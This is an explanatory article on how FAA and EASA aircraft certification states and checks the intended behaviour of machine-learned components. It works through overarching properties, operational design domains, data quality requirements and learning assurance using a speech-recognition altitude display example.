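# Capturing the intended behaviour of machine-learned components in EASA and FAA guidance

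## How aircraft certification states what a system must do

Aircraft certification is the process by which a public authority decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to fly. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. A company applying for a certificate must state what each system on the aircraft is meant to do and produce evidence that it does so. Engineers have usually written that statement in sentences and then designed hardware and code to match. A machine-learned component, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image, gets its behaviour from examples, and nobody writes down the rule it follows. Both authorities are now working out what an applicant should write instead and how anyone could check it.

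### The intended-function rule

The regulations state what a system must do in terms of its "intended function", a phrase older than airborne software. *§ 4b.606 Equipment, systems, and installations* (FAA copy, 2022), from the US regulations that preceded the present code, required systems to "perform their intended functions reliably under all reasonably foreseeable operating conditions". The wording is nearly the same in the older European rule, *JAR 25.1309 Equipment, systems and installations* (FAA copy, 2022), and the later American one, *§ 25.1309 Equipment, systems, and installations* (FAA, 2013). For large aeroplanes today, *§ 25.1301 Function and installation* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) requires each installed item to be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function". For small aeroplanes, *§ 23.2500 Airplane level systems requirements* (Code of Federal Regulations)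 requires safety-related systems to perform their intended function throughout the operating and environmental limits for which the aircraft is certified.

None of these rules lists the functions. The applicant states them, and the authority then holds the design to that statement. A vague or incomplete statement therefore weakens every later judgement of the design. The rules also require the functions to work in the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, so a device that works only in smooth air on a clear day does not comply if the aircraft will fly in anything else.

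Applicants must also address how systems can fail. They do this through a system safety assessment, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes as a structured process for identifying the risks in a design and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. The same rulemaking removed the requirement that equipment "function properly when installed" where safe operation does not depend on it. For example, a cabin entertainment screen does not have to work, provided it does not catch fire.

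### From aircraft to item: an altitude alert

An altitude alert is a simple conventional device that warns the crew if the aircraft strays from its assigned altitude, which they have set on a dial. Suppose the applicant starts with a requirement on the whole aircraft: it shall help the crew keep to the assigned altitude. The engineers use this to write a requirement on the alerting system, which shall warn the crew within two seconds whenever the aircraft's altitude differs from the selected one by more than 200 feet. They then write a more detailed requirement on an item, meaning a piece of hardware or software with clear boundaries. In this case the item is software, which shall read the measured altitude *h* and the selected altitude *s* ten times a second, and switch the warning on if |*h* − *s*| > 200. Engineers can implement this last requirement in a line or two of code.

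Traceability lets an engineer follow this chain in both directions. The engineer can trace a line of code up through the software, system and aircraft requirements, giving a reason for each step, and can work back down to check that no part of a higher requirement has been lost.

Verification means checking that the implementation meets its requirements. In this example, a tester sets the difference to 199 feet, then to 201, and checks the warning each time. Other engineers test the box with its real sensors and display, and finally test the aircraft with the box installed.

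Validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones, and the altitude alert as just written would fail it. Suppose the crew is level at 10,000 feet and is cleared to climb to 18,000. When they dial in the new altitude, the difference becomes 8,000 feet, so the warning comes on and stays on for nearly the whole climb. The code correctly implements its requirement. The engineers made the mistake one level up, when they changed "stray from" to "differ from" and lost the condition that the aircraft must have reached the selected altitude before it can depart from it. A tester who works from the software requirement will not catch this, but a reviewer who compares the system requirement with its parent, or a pilot who reads it, may.

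Some requirements arise from design choices rather than from higher-level requirements. For example, because altimeter readings jitter, a programmer may decide that the warning should come on only after five successive readings outside the band. Engineers call this a derived requirement. The name is confusing because, as Holloway (2019) points out in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, "derived" here is the opposite of "refined". Derived requirements need a safety engineer's attention because they can cause harm that no one at a higher level foresaw. In rough air, the readings might repeatedly cross the 200-foot line, restarting the count each time and keeping the warning silent.

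The worse a failure would be, the more of this checking an applicant must do. The safety assessment sorts failures into five classes (catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect), which correspond to assurance levels A to E. An altitude alert would be well below level A, since the crew still has its altimeters. The level also depends on the kind of aircraft. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, level D may be enough on a small uncrewed aircraft even for a system that could cause loss of control.

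Four industry documents describe how to do the work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the ARP documents, and RTCA, an aviation standards organisation, the DO ones:

- ARP4754A (2010) covers the development of aircraft and systems, including the flow of requirements from one level to the next.
- ARP4761 (1996) gives methods for the safety assessment from which the assurance levels follow.
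- DO-178C (2011) covers software, from its requirements through to code and tests.
- DO-254 (2000) does the equivalent job for electronic hardware.

### Where the chain breaks when behaviour is learned

In supervised learning, a developer replaces the written rule with examples. EASA's definition, which Brat, in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, reproduces, is "learning a function that maps an input to an output" from sample pairs. Each pair joins an input *x* to a label *y*, the answer that the developer wants for it. The model is a formula *f* with adjustable numbers, called weights and written *w*. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer lies from the label, and training is a search for weights that make the average loss small:

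L(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ( *f*(*x*ᵢ; *w*), *y*ᵢ ), summed over the *n* training examples.

Developers divide their examples into three parts. They fit the weights on the training data set. They use the validation data set to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training, which is unrelated to the validation of requirements. They keep the test data set aside until the end, then use it to estimate how the model will perform on new inputs. The estimate is useful only if the parts are independent. Brat, a NASA researcher, gives the example of video, where two frames a moment apart are almost identical. Using one for training and the other for testing makes the score far too high. Brat's team cut its videos into blocks, assigned whole blocks to training or testing, and discarded the edges of the test blocks.

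To build the altitude alert this way, a developer collects recordings of flights, each with its altitudes and dial settings, and asks experienced pilots to mark every moment when a warning should sound. The developer then trains a network on these labels. The resulting alert may work well, and may even stay silent during climbs, because the pilots never marked a climb as a deviation. But nobody will find the 200-foot figure in the network. No programmer worked from a software requirement, and no one can point to one of the network's thousands of weights and name the requirement it implements.

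Machine learning breaks one step in the chain of requirements, the step from the system requirement down to the network's weights. The requirements on the aircraft and on the alerting system are still written in sentences. Ordinary software runs the network's arithmetic, and engineers can trace that software to the definition of the network and test it by the usual means. But the FAA says that the links between the system requirement and the weights "are broken", and that the designer can neither derive requirements that describe the learned implementation nor validate them by showing that they cover the level above. Monzon Diaz, a certification expert at Airbus, describes the change as an inversion in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation*. Conventional developers write rules that produce behaviour, whereas in machine learning the expected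 behaviour is an input and the rules are the output. Monzon Diaz thinks this is why assurance by requirements does not fit, and why EASA has proposed what it calls learning assurance.

The loss is tolerable for an altitude alert because the system requirement is precise. An engineer could run the network over a fine grid of altitudes and compare each output with the 200-foot rule. When the lowest remaining requirement is something like "locate the runway", there is no such rule, and the labels may be the only detailed account of what counts as a correct answer.

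### Three overarching properties

When a technology does not fit the standards, one response is to ask what the standards were meant to secure. In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists from industry and government in several countries to a workshop on this question. Mike DeWalt, formerly the agency's chief adviser on software, had started the effort. The aim was to reduce the existing assurance objectives for software, hardware and mixed systems to a small set, which the participants first called "meta-objectives". By September 2016 they had three "overarching properties" to present at a public workshop in Texas, where reactions ranged from fury to enthusiasm. C. Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer and member of the working group, published the settled text in 2019 as an explanation, not official guidance.

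The properties offer a second route to approval, and companies that prefer DO-178C may keep using it. They add no new ideas about safety. Holloway (2022) calls them "a novel expression of time-honored principles" in *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1*. Their wording is as follows.

- **Intent** requires of the defined intended behaviour that it be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
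- **Correctness** holds when the implementation "is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" and remains so "under foreseeable operating conditions".
- **Innocuity** concerns "any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior", and holds when every such part has "no unacceptable impact".

The group deliberately chose unfamiliar terms over "requirements", "validation" and "verification" because, as Holloway explains, people who think they know a word tend to ignore its definition. Desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those imposed by the safety assessment and the regulations. Holloway describes it as a "collective intellectual understanding" of what the product has to do. The defined intended behaviour is the record of that understanding, typically a set of written requirements. Foreseeable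 operating conditions include all known conditions, normal and abnormal, inside and outside the system. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

Holloway gives two reasons for requiring innocuity rather than forbidding anything extra. Companies reuse components of which they need only a part, and design choices create derived requirements like the five-reading rule. An engineer can usually identify the surplus in conventional software, but in a neural network it is hard to say which weights the defined intended behaviour requires.

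Unlike the other two, Intent is stated without mentioning the implementation. It compares a written record with a need that ultimately exists in people's heads, so no test of the implementation can establish it. A test feeds the system an input and compares the output with an expected result, which comes from the record. With the faulty altitude alert, the tester sets *h* to 10,000 and *s* to 18,000, reads in the requirement that the warning should sound, hears it sound, and records a pass. A thousand more passes like this would be good evidence of Correctness, but they would not show whether a crew wants a warning throughout every climb.

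A pilot would notice the trouble within a minute in a simulator, and applicants are wise to run such trials. In these trials, however, the comparison with the need comes from the pilot's judgement, not from the expected results in the test plan. Trials can reveal that the record is incomplete, but they cannot show that it is complete, because a lack of complaints counts only for the situations the pilots flew, and completeness covers every need, including those nobody thought to try. A trial can also conceal a gap in the record if the device happens to behave well in a case that the record omits.

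### Prerequisites, assumptions and the question of sufficiency

Six things must exist before anyone can claim the properties for a product: the defined intended behaviour, a definition of the failure conditions, a record of the safety assessment, a record of the foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation itself, and assurance levels that follow from the failure conditions. The working group also allows two assumptions that applicants need only state: that the safety assessment is separate from the properties, and that stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour.

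Much depends on this last assumption. The formal definition covers only needs that stakeholders *express*, so a need that no one has noticed is either outside the definition or assumed not to exist. Holloway defends the choice on the record, arguing that aviation has long inferred competence from adherence to its rules and guidelines, with good results, and that the group can require applicants to justify the assumption if events prove it wrong. That is reasonable for an altitude alert, which pilots can discuss in plain terms. It is less reasonable for tasks that experts perform well but describe badly, which are the tasks for which engineers are most tempted to use machine learning.

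Eight constraints govern how an applicant may demonstrate the properties. For instance, the means of showing Intent must be commensurate with the assurance level, and the implementation must work in the real system or in a representative environment. Another constraint, particularly important for learned components, is that if a development uses intermediate levels of requirements between the record and the implementation, the applicant must define a way of showing that each level is correct and then follow it. Holloway's reason is that engineers have no trustworthy way to compare the implementation directly with the record, except in unrealistically simple cases. The statement of Correctness mentions only the record and the implementation, so an applicant without intermediate requirements could in principle still show Correctness, but the developer of a neural network would have to rely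 on that direct comparison.

Holloway calls it an assumption that the three properties are sufficient. Since 2016 the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This is limited support, because desired behaviour is so broad that almost any flaw a critic names counts as a need missing from the record, and therefore as a failure of Intent. The properties may well be sufficient, but partly because Intent covers whatever the other two do not, which also makes it the hardest of the three to show.

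### Arguing that a product has the properties

The working group first tried to write criteria against which an assessor could check a product. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, and the group turned to explicit arguments. Daw and Holloway explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that a checklist works where everyone already agrees on the objectives. It is not enough for a new technology, because the applicant must propose and justify the objectives as well as meet them.

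*An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) shows how to build such an argument. It has a conclusion, one or more premises that the audience already accepts, and reasoning that explains why the premises should lead the audience to the conclusion. Bindings tie each term to something definite, such as a named document. Defeaters are statements that might stop the audience from believing the conclusion. When a premise needs support, it becomes the conclusion of a further argument, forming a tree that ends in premises nobody disputes.

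Wasson and Holloway's example is a learned subsystem that chooses avoidance manoeuvres for a small uncrewed aircraft. The argument for Correctness starts from the definition of the property and needs two premises: that the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, and that the definition of that behaviour accounts for the foreseeable operating conditions. The first premise requires that the subsystem meets its satisfaction criteria, that the criteria are acceptable, and that the methods are acceptable. These claims rest in turn on a verification report and a verification plan. The usual methods, such as tests against detailed requirements, are much less meaningful for a learned component, so Wasson and Holloway sketch a probabilistic method instead and leave its essential properties for future research to specify. They add that the field has few leads on how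 to demonstrate the absence of unintended behaviour, which Innocuity would require.

The argument for Intent is much shorter. By definition, the subsystem possesses Intent if its defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Wasson and Holloway stop there and invite readers to develop the branch themselves. For the altitude alert, one could add pilot reviews, simulator sessions and reports of past incidents as evidence, along with the defeater "unless the crew selects a new altitude while level". All of this evidence concerns people's judgement of a document. An assessor asks whether the argument has the proper form, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether the whole argument justifies as much confidence as the assurance level requires. The assessor should not ask for proof that the stakeholders knew what they needed, since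 the applicant may assume that they did.

A single machine-learning term can relate to more than one of the properties. According to Daw and Holloway, generalisation, which is a model's performance on inputs outside its training data, relates to all three. How well the model must generalise is a requirement, so it belongs to Intent. Showing that the model meets that requirement belongs to Correctness. How it behaves on inputs beyond anything the developers tested belongs to Innocuity. Daw and Holloway also list published attempts to apply the properties to learned components. In one, engineers working on a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply established Innocuity, but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because their data were not representative enough.

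## How EASA turns intended behaviour into requirements on conditions and data

Before an applicant can show that a data set is representative, it must write down what the data should represent. EASA published a procedure for this in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Most of the procedure consists of numbered objectives, such as CO-04 and DA-03. EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance" to many of them, which outlines the evidence it expects to accept. The paper is not binding. EASA wrote it to give companies an early view of what it will probably want from them.

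The levels in the title describe how much authority the AI-based system has. At Level 1, the system offers support, and a person makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system may also choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Issue 02 does not cover Level 3, where the system acts with remote monitoring or none.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

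Development assurance is the conventional chain from requirements down to code. EASA keeps this method for the system as a whole, but accepts that the layers of design that rely on learning need "significant adaptations or changes" to it. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explained that this is because learned behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements" and cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

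Even when engineers cannot trace a weight to a requirement, they can examine the process that produced it. Learning assurance is based on this idea, and EASA defines it as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The resulting component should meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise well enough to new data, and stay robust in all foreseeable conditions. Because this definition assumes that the requirements already exist, learning assurance bears mainly on Correctness, in terms of the overarching properties, and Intent depends on what the applicant writes before training begins.

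EASA applies learning assurance to an "AI/ML constituent", a bounded group of hardware and software items that support one function. At least one item contains a trained model. The others prepare the model's input and process its output, and engineers can develop them in the usual way.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with increasingly detailed requirements on the way down and the matching tests on the way up. EASA draws a W because engineers check a learned model once after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The W goes back to a 2020 study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. Their second report, *CoDANN II*, names the following steps in the W.

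- Down the first stroke, engineers write the requirements for the constituent, collect and prepare the data, and plan the learning process. They train the model at the bottom.
- Up the second stroke, they verify the learning process by checking how the trained model performs.
- Down the third stroke, they turn the trained model into an inference model, which is the version that will run on board.
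- Up the last stroke, they verify the inference model, check the data and the learning a second time, and test the constituent against the requirements with which they began.

A dotted line in EASA's diagram separates conventional development assurance, above, from the adapted methods, below. The parts of the system that contain no learned model go through an ordinary V-shaped process in parallel. If a trained model performs badly, engineers may return to the data or the requirements and repeat the steps that follow. Objective DA-01 requires the applicant to describe the whole process in a plan, including how it connects with development assurance.

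### From tasks to an operational domain

The altitude alert warns a crew that strays from the altitude on its dial, but it can't detect that the crew has dialled the wrong one. Suppose a company wants to catch such mistakes with a cleared-altitude display. A speech-recognition network extracts from the aircraft's radio audio the altitude that the controller has assigned to this aircraft, and the display shows it beside the dial. The pilots compare the two altitudes and decide what to do, so this is a Level 1 system.

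Under EASA's objectives, the company first lists the people who will use the display, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training (CO-01). It then identifies their goals and the high-level tasks they will perform with the system (CO-02), and defines the boundary of the system (CO-03). In this case, the users are the two pilots, their task is to check the dial against the controller's clearance, and the system consists of the radio feed, the AI/ML constituent and the display.

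Objective CO-04 requires a concept of operations, a document that describes precisely how people will operate the system and who does what. Its core is a set of scenarios, which EASA defines as sequences of actions, in a given context, that respond to a triggering event and aim at fulfilling a task. In one scenario, a controller clears the aircraft to climb to 18,000 feet, the display shows 18,000, and a pilot notices that the dial reads 16,000. EASA also wants scenarios in which the system performs badly. In one, the display is wrong, and a pilot who trusts it changes a correct dial setting to an incorrect one.

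The concept of operations must also define the operational domain (OD), the conditions under which the whole system is to work as intended, including weather, geography and the aircraft's operating limits. Where the range of one condition depends on another, the applicant should record the dependence. Aviation engineers have always written down operating conditions, but EASA considers the usual practice too informal for learned components. It calls a precise concept of operations essential for collecting sufficient and representative data. The company can therefore use the document that describes how pilots will use the display to determine which radio recordings it needs.

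The OD is narrower than the "foreseeable operating conditions" in the overarching properties, which include every known condition, normal or abnormal. Static from a nearby thunderstorm is foreseeable even if the company leaves it out of the OD. The company must still decide what the display should do in the storm, and the safety assessment must cover that decision.

### The function stays in words

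Under EASA's Objective DA-02, the applicant must write at least these six kinds of requirement for the constituent: safety, information security, functional, operational, interface, and other non-functional requirements such as scalability. The operational requirements include monitoring whether the constituent is within its proper conditions, detecting input unlike the data used in development, and recording data for later investigation.

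The functional requirement for the display might be that when a controller assigns an altitude to this aircraft, the constituent shall output that altitude within three seconds, and that it shall output nothing at all other times. A safety requirement might allow a wrong output for at most one clearance in 10,000. Anyone on the project can read these requirements, and a pilot can dispute them.

Under EASA's procedure, the company specifies the function, and training determines only how to get from the audio to the altitude. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) goes further and treats even the function's intended behaviour as "inferred from a body of data".

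However, how completely that sentence defines the intended behaviour depends on the task. Controllers sometimes say "expect flight level one eight zero" to announce a clearance that will come later. They also correct themselves in mid-transmission, giving one altitude and then another. The company should extend the functional requirement to cover both cases, since any controller could explain them. In cases that nobody thinks of, the people who label the recordings will have to choose an answer, and the network will learn from their choices. The written requirement is then correct but incomplete, and the labels contain decisions about the intended behaviour that no one has reviewed as requirements.

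### Where the component must work

The conditions in an OD are usually too coarse to guide data collection, so EASA introduces a finer description for the constituent, the operational design domain (ODD). Car makers use the same term for the conditions in which a whole automated driving system may operate, which would be closer to EASA's OD. Objective DA-03 requires the applicant to define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to those of the OD where the two correspond. For the cleared-altitude display, part of the result might look like this, where the signal-to-noise ratio measures how far the speech stands out from the static.

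| Parameter | OD (whole system) | ODD (AI/ML constituent) | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 5 to 40 decibels | 10 to 40 decibels | Narrower |
| Speaking rate | 100 to 220 words a minute | 80 to 240 words a minute, but at most 180 below 20 decibels | Wider in clear audio, with a lower maximum in static |
| Speaker | Controllers on European routes, speaking English | English in the accents of 24 listed first languages | More detailed, and in words |
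| Audio sampling rate | Not stated | 16,000 samples a second | New |

EASA allows an operational design domain (ODD) to contain parameters that have no counterpart in the operational domain (OD), typically because they come from a sensor, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image or the sensitivity of a microphone. Some parameters, especially in computer vision, must be defined in words. A parameter's range may be narrower in the ODD than in the OD if the model performs well enough only in part of the OD range. In exceptional cases the range may be wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model's performance within the narrower one.

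The dependence between parameters matters because separate ranges describe a box, and the real conditions may not fill it. Write *r* for the signal-to-noise ratio and *v* for the speaking rate. The table allows every pair with

10 ≤ *r* ≤ 40 and 80 ≤ *v* ≤ *m*(*r*), where *m*(*r*) = 180 if *r* < 20 and 240 otherwise.

This removes the corner of the box where a controller speaks very fast through heavy static. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization* uses the flight envelope as an example. The speeds at which an aeroplane can fly depend on its altitude, so separate ranges for speed and altitude would include combinations that no aeroplane can reach.

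EASA wants the applicant to pay attention to unusual data as the work proceeds. An edge case has a rare value of one parameter, and a corner case has a rare combination of several. The applicant should also identify combinations that cannot occur in practice. An outlier lies outside the ODD. An inlier is an error whose value looks normal, which makes it harder to find. An example is a label of 16,000 feet on a recording in which the controller said 18,000.

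None of this describes the output. Another company could build a component that extracts radio frequencies from the same audio, and its ODD could match the table line for line. Adding rows would not solve this. For example, a parameter for whether a transmission contains a correction would require collecting such transmissions and testing the network on them, but it would not specify whether the display should show the controller's first altitude or the second. That has to come from a functional requirement, or else from the labels.

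An applicant can also use the ODD to make the problem easier. EASA suggests that refining the ODD could stop once the model meets certain performance requirements, and it permits a range narrower than the OD. In the example, this leaves a gap between 5 and 10 decibels where the display should work but the network is not required to. The monitoring required under DA-02 lets the system detect when it is in this gap and blank the figure. This design is honest, and probably safe if the pilots know about it. But pilots are most likely to mishear a clearance in heavy static, so the company has excluded the conditions in which they most need help. Narrowing the ODD further would make the performance requirement easier to meet but the display less useful.

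EASA's guidance is less clear on how an applicant should get from an OD to a good set of ODD parameters. EASA expects industry standards to supply the definitions, and its own advice is brief. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds only "limited guidance" on turning assumptions about operations into material for learning assurance, and applies safety-by-design methods to fill the gap.

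### Requirements on the data

After defining the conditions, the applicant writes data quality requirements (DQRs) under objective DA-04 for all training, testing and verification data. EASA starts from ED-76A, an existing European standard for processing aeronautical data, and adds requirements specific to machine learning. The DQRs must cover the data's relevance to the intended use, origin, labelling, format, accuracy and resolution. They must also cover traceability through every processing step, protection from corruption, completeness, representativeness, and the independence of the training, validation and test data sets from one another.

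For the display, a requirement on origin might specify recordings from named air traffic sectors and types of radio. A requirement on accuracy might limit wrong labels to one in 100,000. If the labels were wrong as often as the network is allowed to be, testing the network against them would be meaningless. EASA also wants confidence that the data apply to the period of use, so the company would need new recordings if controllers changed their standard phrases. If the data involve people, the applicant should consider how they differ, and EASA gives accents as an example.

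Completeness and representativeness are easy to confuse, and the display shows why both matter. A complete data set covers the whole ODD. A representative one contains the various conditions in roughly the proportions that the aircraft will meet. Suppose the network gets one clearance in 20,000 wrong when the signal is clear, and one in 1,000 when it is noisy. If a fraction *p* of transmissions is noisy, the overall error rate is

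(1 − *p*) × 0.00005 + *p* × 0.001.

The safety requirement sets a limit of 0.0001, so the network passes only if *p* is below about 5.3 per cent. With 4 per cent noisy recordings in the test data set, the rate is 0.000088 and the network passes. On a route where 20 per cent of transmissions are noisy, its rate is 0.00024 and it fails. The ranges in the ODD are the same in both cases. To make the safety requirement definite, the company must therefore specify how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions can occur, or set a separate limit for noisy audio.

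EASA expects stricter DQRs at higher assurance levels. For a critical constituent, the data sets must meet the full definition of independence, but for a less critical one EASA might accept some overlap between the test data set and the training and validation sets. Applicants may not know the entire history of data from outside the company, such as open-source collections, so EASA lets them treat a later stage as the data's origin if they explain how they dealt with the earlier stages.

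The requirement on labelling affects intended behaviour most directly. The company might have two licensed controllers label each recording separately and ask a third to settle disagreements. It would also have to give them instructions, including one for "expect flight level one eight zero". An instruction to label such phrases as containing no assigned altitude would determine what the display must do when a controller uses them. This is a functional decision, but it sits among the requirements on data, so a reviewer who reads only the functional requirements will miss it. Copying the instruction into the functional requirements would take one sentence, but EASA does not explicitly ask for that.

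Objective DA-05 extends the requirements to data in flight. If engineers filter static out of the training recordings, the software on board must filter the radio audio in the same way, or the network will receive input of a kind absent from its training data.

### Expert review and derived requirements

The applicant describes a preliminary architecture for the constituent (DA-06), then validates that architecture and all the requirements so far (DA-07). EASA leaves validation to existing methods, such as those of ARP4754B, the revised industry document on developing aircraft and systems, but is more specific about the ODD. Experts in system integration and experts in developing the constituent should review whether the ODD parameters, including those defined in words, are correct and complete, along with their ranges and dependences. They should also check that the OD, the ODD and the functional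 requirements agree.

These experts are engineers, and their training will affect what they notice. A radio engineer would see that the table has no row for two people transmitting at once, which produces a squeal over both voices. A pilot or controller would be more likely to ask about the word "expect". EASA addresses users' input under objective CO-05, where the applicant documents how it has taken that input into account. A company that wants the review to test Intent as well as technical consistency should show the table, the functional requirements and the labelling instructions to both engineers and users.

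The review is also the only check on whether the list of parameters is complete. Engineers can measure how well a data set covers the list, but they have no comparable measure of how well the list covers the conditions an aircraft will meet, because a missing parameter doesn't show up as a gap in coverage. If nobody has thought of overlapping transmissions, the data set can satisfy every DQR without containing any. All validation by review has this weakness, including that of the altitude alert, but it matters more here because errors in the list carry over into the data and then into the network.

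Many requirements will appear only after this review. For example, engineers may find during training that the network needs a different sampling rate or fails with certain accents, and then write derived requirements. EASA expects these to come from the ODD parameters, the DQRs and the pre-processing, and later from choosing, training and implementing the model. The applicant must pass all of them to the people responsible for the system and the safety assessment (DA-08), then validate them and determine their effects (DA-09). The reviewers identify the function each one supports to judge how serious a failure would be.

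In the blank display example, the functional requirement calls for no output when the controller has not assigned an altitude. During training, engineers add a derived requirement for no output when the signal-to-noise ratio is below 10 decibels. Both requirements are reasonable, but a blank display can now mean either that no altitude was assigned or that the signal was too noisy. A pilot who has missed a clearance in heavy static may conclude that there was none. An engineer who looks only at the network would probably miss this problem, because the network meets both requirements. A safety engineer who asks what the crew will infer from a blank display can find it and call for a separate warning that the system is unavailable. EASA uses DA-08 and DA-09 to make sure that someone in that role sees the derived requirement.

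In conventional software, derived requirements are usually few compared with those that engineers can trace to higher-level requirements. For a learned component, they may include much of the detailed description of conditions and data, which the team works out as it learns what the network can do. DA-09 is therefore more important than its place at the end of the sequence suggests.

### What Issue 02 excludes

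EASA does not yet consider this procedure good enough for the most critical functions. It has little operating experience with the guidance, and for some of the harder objectives it has no accepted means of compliance at the highest levels. It will therefore at first accept only constituents with no items at assurance level A or B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. Comparable limits apply to air traffic control equipment.

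EASA will at first accept only items at level D for unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. The applicant has no labels to help identify the parameters of the ODD, so defining the conditions is harder, and the methods for estimating performance on new data are less mature. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is outside the scope of Issue 02.

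In conventional design, engineers can sometimes reduce the work by giving an item a lower assurance level because another part of the system protects against its failure. EASA will not allow this for items inside an AI/ML constituent until it has more experience. If the safety assessment puts the altitude display at level C, the company cannot move its network to level D by arguing that the pilots also hear the radio.

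Finally, the model must be frozen at the time of approval. The company may retrain it on the ground and seek approval for the new version, but the model may not keep learning in service. This ensures that the evidence for approval still applies to the model in use. Operating conditions can still change, and EASA warns that a model may become less accurate as its environment diverges from the training data. For example, controllers might adopt new phrases, or an airline might open routes with different accents. The company must therefore monitor whether the ODD still describes the conditions in which the display operates.

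### From guidance to rules

Much of this procedure dates from Issue 01, which EASA published in December 2021 as *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*. It covered learning assurance, from requirements and data management to verification of the model on board, but only for Level 1 systems, which assist a person. Issue 02 added Level 2, a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, and an introductory section on the OD and the ODD. EASA also reworded one of its aims, from the absence of "unintended function" to the absence of "unintended behaviour". The newer phrase suits a learned component better, because a network can respond wrongly in some conditions without having an extra function that an engineer could find and remove.

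EASA began turning the guidance into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into four parts: a general framework, the means of complying with it, changes to the rules for the aviation domains named in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes.

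The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the law that defines EASA's role, so that future aviation rules on AI take these requirements into account. A company seeking approval for the cleared-altitude display would thus meet the Act's requirements through aviation rules, and would most naturally address the article on data governance in its DQRs.

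On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications that respond to Section 2 of the Act, and as the basis for a framework that could later extend across aviation. The notice continues the approach of Issue 02 in several respects. According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace, it covers assistance to people (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2), and gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

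The differences are in scope and the grading of risk. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone regulation blog 120magl, reports that the specifications still cover supervised and unsupervised learning and still exclude models that learn in service. They sort hazards into five classes, from H1 for fatalities to H5 for no impact, and assign assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. They also exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that account is accurate, EASA may be preparing to allow functions whose failure would be hazardous, one class below catastrophic, which Issue 02 initially excludes. The comparison is inexact, because Issue 02 limits the assurance level of items inside the constituent, while the proposed limit applies to the consequences of a system's failure.

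In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA keeps the basic division of the applicant's task. It describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function within its "declared operational domain", supported by controls on how the applicant collects, selects and labels data. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other questions, what the system should not be used for. An applicant can answer that only partly with an ODD. The company behind the altitude display could set a range in the ODD to exclude weak radio signals, but it would need a sentence to tell pilots that they must not use the display in place of reading the clearance back to the controller.

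The consultation on the notice closed on 10 February 2026. EASA had planned a second notice for 2026 to carry the general framework into the rules for each domain, including the airworthiness rules under which it certifies aircraft. Its September 2026 paper lists the first notice and Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, published that June, but neither a second notice nor a decision adopting the specifications, so the specifications were still a proposal at that point. The schedule still allows some time, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the current phase of the work running until 2027. The law behind the proposal has also been under review. Nine days after the notice appeared, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the Basic Regulation.

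In the meantime, EASA can apply the objectives of Issue 02 to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which the agency and the applicant record how they will handle a matter the existing rules do not settle.

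## How EASA's guidance checks data sets and trained models

Once the company developing the cleared-altitude display has written its ODD and data quality requirements, it must show that its recordings satisfy them. Later it must show that the trained network satisfies the requirements on the constituent. Issue 02 covers the recordings in its data management (DM) objectives and the network in its learning process (LM) objectives. It sets almost no acceptable levels itself. Under LM-02, the applicant chooses and documents them while preparing for training, which makes it harder to pick a level afterwards that suits the result.

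### Completeness: counting filled cells

Objective DM-07 requires the applicant to verify the data against the DQRs throughout the data management process. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells. Engineers split each parameter's range into bins, and every combination of one bin from each parameter forms a cell. They then count the data points in each cell. An empty cell means the data set has no example of that combination of conditions.

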